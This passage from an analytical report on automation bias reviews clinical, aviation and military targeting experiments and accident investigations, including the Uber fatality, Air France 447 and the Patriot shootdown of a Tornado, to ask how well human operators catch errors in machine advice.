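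Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a larger effect. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe medicine. In some scenarios the software correctly warned about it. In others it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. The rest had no software check. The students could look up every medicine in a standard reference, and the researchers told them to do so because the alerts were occasionally wrong.

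With no software check, the students missed the unsafe medicine in 49 per cent of scenarios. Correct warnings cut this to 8 per cent, and misleading software raised it to 78 per cent, so correct warnings reduced these errors more than missing warnings increased them. If the software were right in nine scenarios out of ten and the students behaved the same way, they would miss the unsafe medicine in about 15 per cent of scenarios, far fewer than without it. The students also left out the safe medicine in 64 per cent of scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7 per cent without software.

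The design may exaggerate the harm, because each missing warning came with a false one. A student who had just dealt with a false alarm may have thought she had found the problem with that patient and stopped looking. Similarly, if targeting software warns about a clinic to the north of a target, staff who adjust the attack to avoid it may be less likely to notice an unflagged school to the south.

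Radiologists also made more mistakes when a supposed AI product gave them wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

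These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some mammograms are hard, and a reader may choose the wrong category without any prompting. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, has a similar problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, and some trainees would probably have given the same answer unaided. Both Skitka and Lyell's group avoided this problem by including people, or scenarios, with no aid.

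The table restates the results as the share of machine errors that the operators caught. For the mammograms, it counts an error as caught only if the radiologist replaced it with the right category.

| Experiment | Machine's error | Caught | Right answers without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students working alone | Event not announced | 59% | 97% |
| Skitka, students working alone | Wrong instruction | 35% | Nearly 100% |
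| Skitka, students alone or in pairs | Wrong instruction | 46% | Not tested |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Missing warning | 22% | 51% |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | False warning | 36% | 93% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Wrong category | 20% | Not given |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Wrong category | 46% | Not given |

Results from real clinical work are sometimes better. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians caught about three-quarters of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The errors they accepted still led to unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases. Clinicians may have caught so many errors because they can check a heart tracing quickly and have done so many times.

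*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6 per cent of cases. This figure is much smaller than those in the table but isn't comparable with them, because its denominator includes cases in which the clinician was wrong from the start or the advice was right. The clinicians had also formed a view before they received the advice, while the analyst with the yellow box sees the machine's answer first. This difference could well matter, although comparing separate studies can't establish that it does.

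### How much experience helps

Experience helped in the mammogram experiment when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists then gave the right category 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers and 19.8 per cent for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, all three groups scored between 80 and 82 per cent. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would therefore see little difference between experts and beginners.

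Inexperienced radiologists also rejected about 20 per cent of correct suggestions, and they corrected about the same share of wrong ones. If these rates held across all 40 later mammograms, their final ratings would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time, so these readers would have done better by accepting every one. Very experienced readers would have reached about 71 per cent, because they corrected many errors but lost nearly all of this gain by changing correct suggestions.

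These calculations are rough, and they use a strict standard that counts choosing a neighbouring category as a mistake even where the patient's treatment would hardly change. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers are biased. It also warns of algorithm aversion, and the same reader can show both problems on the same day.

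Other specialties show a similar pattern. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its mistakes on hard cases. Hospitals most need experts to disagree with the machine on hard cases, when experts also have the most reason to doubt their own judgment.

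Experience seems to partly protect people against automation bias when it is in the specific judgement they have to make, as with radiologists who have read thousands of mammograms. The pilots had plenty of flying experience, but few could have had much practice with false fire warnings. This suggests that years spent identifying vehicles from the air would help a targeting analyst more than high rank or long service, though probably not enough to catch most errors.

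### Language models and time limits

More recent experiments have used chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial, reported by Qazi and colleagues in 2025, in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. The half who received sound advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, while the half who received advice with planted errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent. All of them had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

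The 12-point gap is smaller than in the mammogram experiment, partly because it averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. The physicians also had to explain their reasoning, which allows more partial credit than choosing a category. Since the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend much on how good language models were in 2025. A better model would make such errors less often, but the trial gives no evidence that physicians would catch a larger share of them.

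Researchers do not yet know whether people defer more to fluent text than to a label or a number. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into finding another interpretation when they are given a coherent recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A targeting system that explains in a paragraph why a man belongs to an armed group may therefore be harder to question than one that gives a score, but so far this is only a reasonable guess.

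Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested the general public in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who could consult one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had made a mistake.

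The second experiment added a time limit. People did worse under time pressure, and a correct chatbot made up for some of the loss. An incorrect one lowered accuracy with or without the limit. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved performance but didn't remove the effect.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists time constraints, high workload and complex tasks as conditions that make automation bias more likely. In the Wharton experiment, however, people followed wrong answers even without a time limit. A commander who gives analysts ten minutes per nomination instead of 20 seconds should expect them to make fewer mistakes of their own, but can't assume that they will use the extra time to look for the machine's mistakes. The experiment is better evidence that people can defer to a machine without being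 rushed than of how much time pressure adds to deference in a military headquarters, because its questions took no special knowledge and little was at stake.

Evidence on workload is also mixed. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly changed the number of automation errors. This is only weak evidence against the proposal in Lyell and Coiera's earlier review that the bias depends on how hard it is to verify the machine's output, because the added complexity seems to have barely made the task harder. The complex cases contained 17 pieces of information instead of 6, but students with no software missed 48 per cent of the unsafe medicines in complex cases and 46 per cent in simple ones. The 1993 experiment is stronger evidence that competing tasks matter, because people caught failures well until they also had to steer and manage fuel.

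### Skill after months with an aid

All these experiments lasted hours at most, so they can't show whether people lose skill by working with a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this in four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel but still carried out some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations of 1,443 patients by experienced doctors before and after the AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

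A drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, is large for such a short period, but the clinics did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively when it was absent, rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The right response for a military force depends on the cause, since an analyst who has lost a skill needs retraining, while one who has acquired a habit might recover after a few shifts without the highlights.

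The study also measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. A decline in unaided performance would probably make doctors worse at catching omission errors, because a doctor who searches less actively will also miss growths that the AI fails to highlight. The study offers less guidance on commission errors, because a doctor who no longer searches the whole bowel may still recognise that a highlighted fold is harmless.

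### From the clinic and cockpit to targeting

The civilian detection rates can't be applied directly to targeting, because the work differs in ways that could raise or lower them. Most of the operators were students or volunteers who knew that no one would be hurt, and an analyst might look harder knowing that people may die. But the students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right and a map that could resolve any doubt, while an analyst may have only a second picture, taken an hour earlier from a worse angle. If people overlook a perfect source on the same screen, there is little reason to expect them to make better use of an imperfect one that takes several minutes to find.

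The aids in these experiments also erred more often than the makers of targeting software would accept. The aid was wrong on 12 per cent of events in Skitka's first experiment, and the supposed AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms. Participants saw enough errors to become suspicious and still missed most of them. An analyst whose system errs once in 200 nominations would have much less reason for suspicion, so her detection rate could be even lower. None of these experiments measured detection at such a low error rate, partly because that would require thousands of trials per person.

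In the engine-fire and prescribing experiments, following the machine looked like the cautious choice, so some of what the researchers counted as bias may have been ordinary prudence. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine can usually land with the other one, while a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft. The students who accepted a false alarm in the prescribing experiment withheld a medicine, which may have seemed safer than giving it. When software nominates a lorry as a missile launcher, an analyst who wants to avoid killing civilians has a reason to resist, so the experiments may overstate how readily she would accept it. An air-defence crew that believes a missile is coming towards it is closer to the pilots, because the crew may die if it waits. Deference may also be more likely when software reports no civilians near a target. According to *Artificial intelligence,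 bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly defer most when the machine advises that a case is normal.

Civilian operators and military targeting analysts both face time pressure and competing tasks, but the analysts often lack the feedback that civilian operators get. A pilot who shuts down an engine learns soon after landing whether it was on fire. A laboratory examines the tissue that an endoscopist removes, and a cardiologist can look at a doubtful heart tracing again the next day. Pilots and clinicians therefore have some chance to discover which of the machine's answers were wrong and adjust how much they rely on it. After an air strike, the vehicle may be a burnt frame in territory that the attacker doesn't control. If the software mistook a lorry for a launcher and the unit records a destroyed launcher, the analyst who approved the target will count the error as another success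 for the software.

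## Experiments on target identification and the decision to shoot

Military versions of these experiments are rarer. The engineer Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that people who receive a computer-generated solution tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and that time pressure can make this worse. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people make targeting decisions in a simulated command post, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. When the aid was fairly reliable, its mistakes harmed their performance more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information.

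Later experiments asked people to decide whether an aircraft or a person was an enemy, or whether to approve a strike, and their results seem to conflict. Students gave up most of their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, Australian trainee officers were not detectably influenced by software labels, and Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than a human analyst. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

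### Judgements with nothing left to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told students that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It couldn't process images, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of whether the student was right. Students weren't told during the task whether any answer was correct.

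The students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed and 1 per cent of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of rounds, so the task was hard but possible. In the rounds with a disagreement, their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

In a second experiment, conducted online with 423 American adults, participants reversed their decisions in 67 per cent of disagreements with the machine. Some dealt with a humanoid that had facial expressions, and others with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The second group reversed their decisions 65 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the first, so the result probably applies to ordinary software too.

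Some of the reversals were improvements. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that were right, $x$ the share of right answers that students gave up after a disagreement, and $y$ the share of wrong answers that they gave up. The share of answers reversed and the accuracy afterwards are then

$$ax+(1-a)y=0.583 \qquad a(1-x)+(1-a)y=0.538$$

With $a=0.721$, the students gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were mistaken, but not enough to make up for listening to a random adviser. (This assumes that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. The same calculation fails for the online group. It implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, whereas the paper's own statistical model finds the opposite.)

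Giving way to the robot was less foolish than it looks. It makes sense to defer to a better judge, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But a student who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a perfect robot in 28 per cent of rounds, and would have about a 9 per cent chance of disagreeing with it six or more times in 12 rounds. A student who thinks she is guessing would expect to disagree with a perfect robot half the time, so she can infer nothing from the disagreements. Participants trusted the robot too much when they assumed at the start that it was competent, because they had little evidence for this beyond its own introduction.

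Students who kept their answer had been more confident in it (66 on a scale of 0 to 100) than those who changed it (49), and changing did not make the second group more confident. A commander who receives a changed answer sees a human and a machine in agreement, which looks like two pieces of evidence, although the human was unsure of both the original answer and the new one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an identification, and participants could switch to it. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.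 Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers. If hardly anyone switched away from advice that agreed with them, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements. This rate measures the influence of the advice rather than automation bias, because it counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. In five practice rounds, with a clear view and no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right in practice later switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per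 cent for those with a perfect score.

The study's main finding is that people's response to AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching after the advice was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a progression from aversion through over-reliance to a sensible balance. The switching rates alone can't establish that, because a 25 per cent rate is over-reliance only if the advice warranted less switching. A separate comparison of people who had done badly during practice gives the interpretation some support. Accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent among those with more background in AI. But the study measured participants' knowledge of AI rather than assigning it, and few people had much, with only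 25 of the roughly 9,000 answering both knowledge questions correctly.

### What the cadets' error rates count

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the nine-country study's 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course, and 45 per cent of those invited took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Half of the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes.

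The main results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
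| Counted as rejecting a right answer from the AI | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to understate how often people followed wrong advice, because their denominator apparently includes rounds with correct advice. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only rounds with wrong advice and are adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The adjustment makes little difference, since the unadjusted rates would be 7.8 and 18.0 per cent if half the rounds had wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public. With so few cases, however, the cadets' true rate could be from about 4 to 12 per cent.

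The cadets caught fewer than 92 per cent of the AI's errors, however. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft received wrong advice that agreed with her, so she doesn't count as having followed it. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If both groups did as well in the main rounds, the cadets ended up with the right answer after wrong advice about 69 per cent of the time and the public about 34 per cent. These estimates are rough, because the main rounds added a time limit and hid some features, while the feedback during practice may have helped people to improve. But they suggest that much of the cadets' advantage in catching errors came from recognising aircraft better, and only part from resisting the AI.

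The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds doesn't fit this. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Only about half of those would have been contradictions, but the analysis includes 516 rounds. The public's 1,592 rounds are likewise close to the expected total of 1,560.

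If the analysis did include every round, the AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the cadets were counted as rejecting it in 229 of them, or 89 per cent. Most of those cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly. A cadet who answered "enemy", received "enemy" from the AI and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms because she hadn't switched. The 44 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI, as is the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to switch may reflect confidence in one's own answer rather than distrust of the system, but that caveat doesn't cover people who agreed with the system.

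The cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time. (The paper's summary tables imply switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.) Taking account of testing is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues regard it as a sign of calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were right half the time. Officers with the same habit would rely too much on software that came with a misleading test report.

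The paper suggests that West Point's education explains the cadets' results but says it can't prove this. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, the public sample came from nine countries, 59 per cent of the cadets studied science or engineering compared with 36 per cent of the public, and West Point selects its students. Surveying cadets before and after a course on AI, with some randomly assigned to take it later, would provide much better evidence that the teaching works.

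### Labels on a scene the shooter can see

People in the drone task had to rely on memory of something they had barely seen, but participants in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, could keep looking. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy controlled a simulated remote gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In others, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first.

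Some of the clips carried boxes and labels like those that commercial vision software produces. Some of the labels were wrong, and the trainees knew that this could happen. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The trainees apparently trusted their own eyes instead. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists, who expect such software to reduce civilian deaths, and pessimists, who expect soldiers to rely on it too much, both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

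Their eyes often misled them. The paper's estimates, if they come from an ordinary logistic model, give the probability of a right decision in the sharper cabin clips as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84+1.72)}}\approx 0.93 \quad\text{(rifle)} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84-1.72)}}\approx 0.29 \quad\text{(camera)}$$

The trainees usually shot the person with the camera. In the blurrier clips, they made the right decision about the camera only an estimated 14 per cent of the time. They could have avoided many of these shots by heeding correct labels, though ignoring the software did protect them from its mistakes. In the clips with a gun or a phone, they made the right decision about 95 per cent of the time, so correct labels could hardly have improved the result.

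The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the sharper camera clips, correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions from 29 to about 38 per cent, or lowered it to about 22, within the margin of error. An effect as large as the robot's would almost certainly have shown up. So the trainees as a group did not simply follow the labels, but the labels may have influenced some of them.

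### Approving a strike when the source is a machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, has by far the largest of the military samples. They built a close replica of a decision-support system in use for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team planned to have personnel assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning that personnel were more reluctant to act on a recommendation when it came from the machine, especially in scenarios with high collateral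 damage.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve a target more readily because a computer proposed it. The other studies offer little support for that idea either. The cadets switched about equally often for an AI (6.5 per cent) and a human analyst (6.1 per cent). In the nine-country survey, people switched most often for a well-tested human, but they preferred a half-tested AI to a half-tested human.

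However, comparing approval rates for human and machine proposals can't show whether the personnel would catch the machine's errors. In a hypothetical example, suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the strikes that analysts propose and 80 per cent of those that a machine proposes. If their refusals are unrelated to which proposals are wrong, the officers are more wary of the machine but still approve 80 per cent of its mistakes. The same person can therefore show both automation bias and this kind of aversion. To measure how often officers catch errors, an experiment would need to plant errors among the proposals.

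The lower approval may also have been reasonable, unless the machine was more reliable than the analysts. An officer can ask an analyst why she thinks a man belongs to an armed group. If the machine gives only a name and a recommendation, it is sensible to ask for more information before a strike that may kill many civilians.

The study's results on explanation fit this reading. When the researchers added "explainable AI" features, which partly show the basis for a recommendation, the aversion weakened. According to the abstract, the features also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But they would improve supervision only if they raised approval of correct recommendations more than approval of wrong ones. A list of intercepted calls and known contacts could look as persuasive for a man the software had wrongly identified as a fighter as for an actual fighter, particularly if the reviewer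 could not check it.

A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) by one of the study's authors argues that decision-support systems may affect warfare in two ways. They may change how people respond to recommendations, and they may let a force find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. The second effect could easily outweigh reluctance among reviewers. If reviewers received ten times as many proposals and approved 80 per cent instead of 90, there would still be almost nine times as many strikes.

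### Why some people deferred and others did not

| Study | Participants | What they could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 students | A symbol for 0.65 seconds | Changed their answer in 58% of disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | An aircraft with some features hidden, for 7 or 10 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | The same aircraft | Switched to the AI's answer in 8% of easier rounds with wrong advice |
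| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | The person, throughout a 20-second clip | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | A recommendation in a replica of targeting software | Trusted the machine less than human analysts |

The percentages in the table have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the groups by how much they deferred. Uncertainty seems to explain more of the pattern than anything else. People deferred most when they had only a faint memory to check the machine against, and had no detectable tendency to defer when they could watch the scene themselves. The same relationship appears within studies. In the drone task, people who were unsure of their answer were more likely to change it, and in the aircraft task, people who had done badly during practice switched more often. An analyst will probably resist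 the label "missile launcher" on a sharp picture of a lorry but be more inclined to accept it on a grainy picture of something long under trees, where the software may well be less accurate too.

A clear view isn't always enough, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions despite having accurate gauges. But they were steering with a joystick and had to look away to check the gauges, whereas the Australian trainees only had to watch the person in front of them. An analyst with a queue of nominations and a second image in another window is more like Skitka's students.

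Dobos and colleagues suspect that the trainees ignored the labels because they had been warned about inaccurate ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because the robot in the drone task also warned people that it could be wrong, and they deferred to it anyway. A warning may work mainly for people who have something better to rely on. Neither experiment tested this directly, since everyone in each received the same warning.

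The stakes affected decisions in at least two of the studies. The Israeli personnel were most averse to the machine when a strike threatened many civilians. In both drone experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", although the instructions stressed that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. People may therefore resist a machine more when it recommends killing than when it recommends holding back. If so, they would resist commission errors that put a civilian on a target list more than false assurances that a building is empty. This caution has limits, since the Australian trainees shot at people who were holding cameras when they thought their colleagues were in danger.

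The three military groups all look less deferential than the civilians in the drone task, but these experiments don't show that military training is the reason. Only the cadet study gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and its cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, which may explain the difference. The Israeli and Australian studies had no civilian comparison group. The personnel in all three studies also knew that the stakes were imaginary and that their decisions would not kill anyone or let anyone escape.

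### A long run of correct nominations

Targeting software that a force adopts should be right much more often than the advisers in these experiments. The robot and the advisers in the aircraft task were right half the time, and each participant made only 10 or 12 decisions, so no one could get used to a machine that was nearly always correct. In the 1993 flight simulation, people became worse at noticing failures in a machine whose reliability stayed constant after about 20 minutes of using it. The targeting experiments come closer to measuring how much people trust a machine on the first day. A sceptical officer might become less careful after 500 sound recommendations, or more careful after one disaster, and none of these results shows which is more likely.

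The robot and aircraft experiments also made people commit to an answer before they received advice. The analyst with the yellow box has no earlier judgement to defend, which could make her defer more to the machine. The Australian clips showed the labels from the start, but the sample was small and participants could watch the scene themselves.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for tests with people who have relevant expertise. Even the more realistic designs reproduce only part of the work. A reviewer in a headquarters may have other duties, a commander waiting for an answer and colleagues who will check the nomination after her. She may also have to find a target or a school that the software has missed. Kahn and colleagues could not measure failures to do this, known as omission errors, because participants could revise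 their answer only after receiving advice.

A military force could fill the largest gap in the research by testing its own analysts. If one target nomination in 200 were wrong, a single analyst would have to review 10,000 nominations to encounter 50 errors. But 200 analysts could each review 200 nominations, one of them wrong, in 67 minutes at 20 seconds per nomination. That would provide 200 chances to catch an error, enough to measure a detection rate of 50 per cent to within about seven percentage points. Repeating the test with new errors after six months of daily use would show whether analysts check less carefully as they come to trust the software.

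## Accident investigations in transport and air defence

Accident investigators can't plant errors or choose who sits at the console, but they study trained operators using real equipment with lives at stake. A good investigation reconstructs the machine's output, what the operators could see, how long they had and what each of them did. It can often show that the accident would probably not have happened if one step had been different. It can't show how often supervision succeeds, because when an operator stops a machine's mistake there is no accident to investigate. Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, acknowledges a similar limit in his own field in *Patriot Wars*. He thinks specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error people make with automated systems, but very weak at predicting how many there will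 be or when.

### A test car and an airliner

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and its software waited a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The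 Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

This was an omission error, since the software gave no useful warning and the operator did nothing. She could see the road without the software and had a brake pedal and full authority to use it, but she wasn't paying attention, as the vigilance research would predict for someone who watches a car drive itself correctly night after night. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Managers could have reviewed video of operators at work but rarely did. Some months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. It isn't clear that a second employee would have saved Herzberg, because their main job had been to log events for the engineers, and having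 a busy partner made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

Ordinary drivers now supervise similar software, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. According to a 2024 brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, the American road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes reportedly involving Autopilot. It found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Knowing the product well does not protect drivers much either. Tesla's president wrote in 2016 that he had driven past exits on Autopilot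 because he was "immersed in emails or calls". These cases don't show how often drivers catch Autopilot's errors, since those who took the wheel in time mostly had nothing to report.

On 1 June 2009, ice on the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, produced inconsistent readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift (a stall). According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were paying attention, but they never showed that they had recognised the stall, despite repeated warnings. The warnings also became misleading when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated its data as invalid. They then stopped, and lowering the nose, which was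 the correct response, could restart them.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the crew's confusion partly to a flurry of alerts and partly to lack of practice, because the automation on an Airbus prevents nearly all stalls. They also note that automation has made flying much safer, so the crash is no argument for removing it. The crash is much better evidence about handovers than about automation bias, since the autopilot had disconnected and the stall warning was correct. Some designers want targeting software to handle clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a human. Like the pilots, that human would receive the hardest cases with the least preparation, and the pilots could not work out what was happening in the four minutes they had.

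### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission in Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards its base. Patriot's computer marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. Friendly aircraft automatically answer an electronic query from the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, but the Tornado did not. With about a minute to decide, the Patriot crew fired.

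The inquiry found fault with both the computer and the information available to its operators. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to fit the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the aircrew had no warning of this. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but had no codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would not have helped if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the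 traffic overhead. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself.

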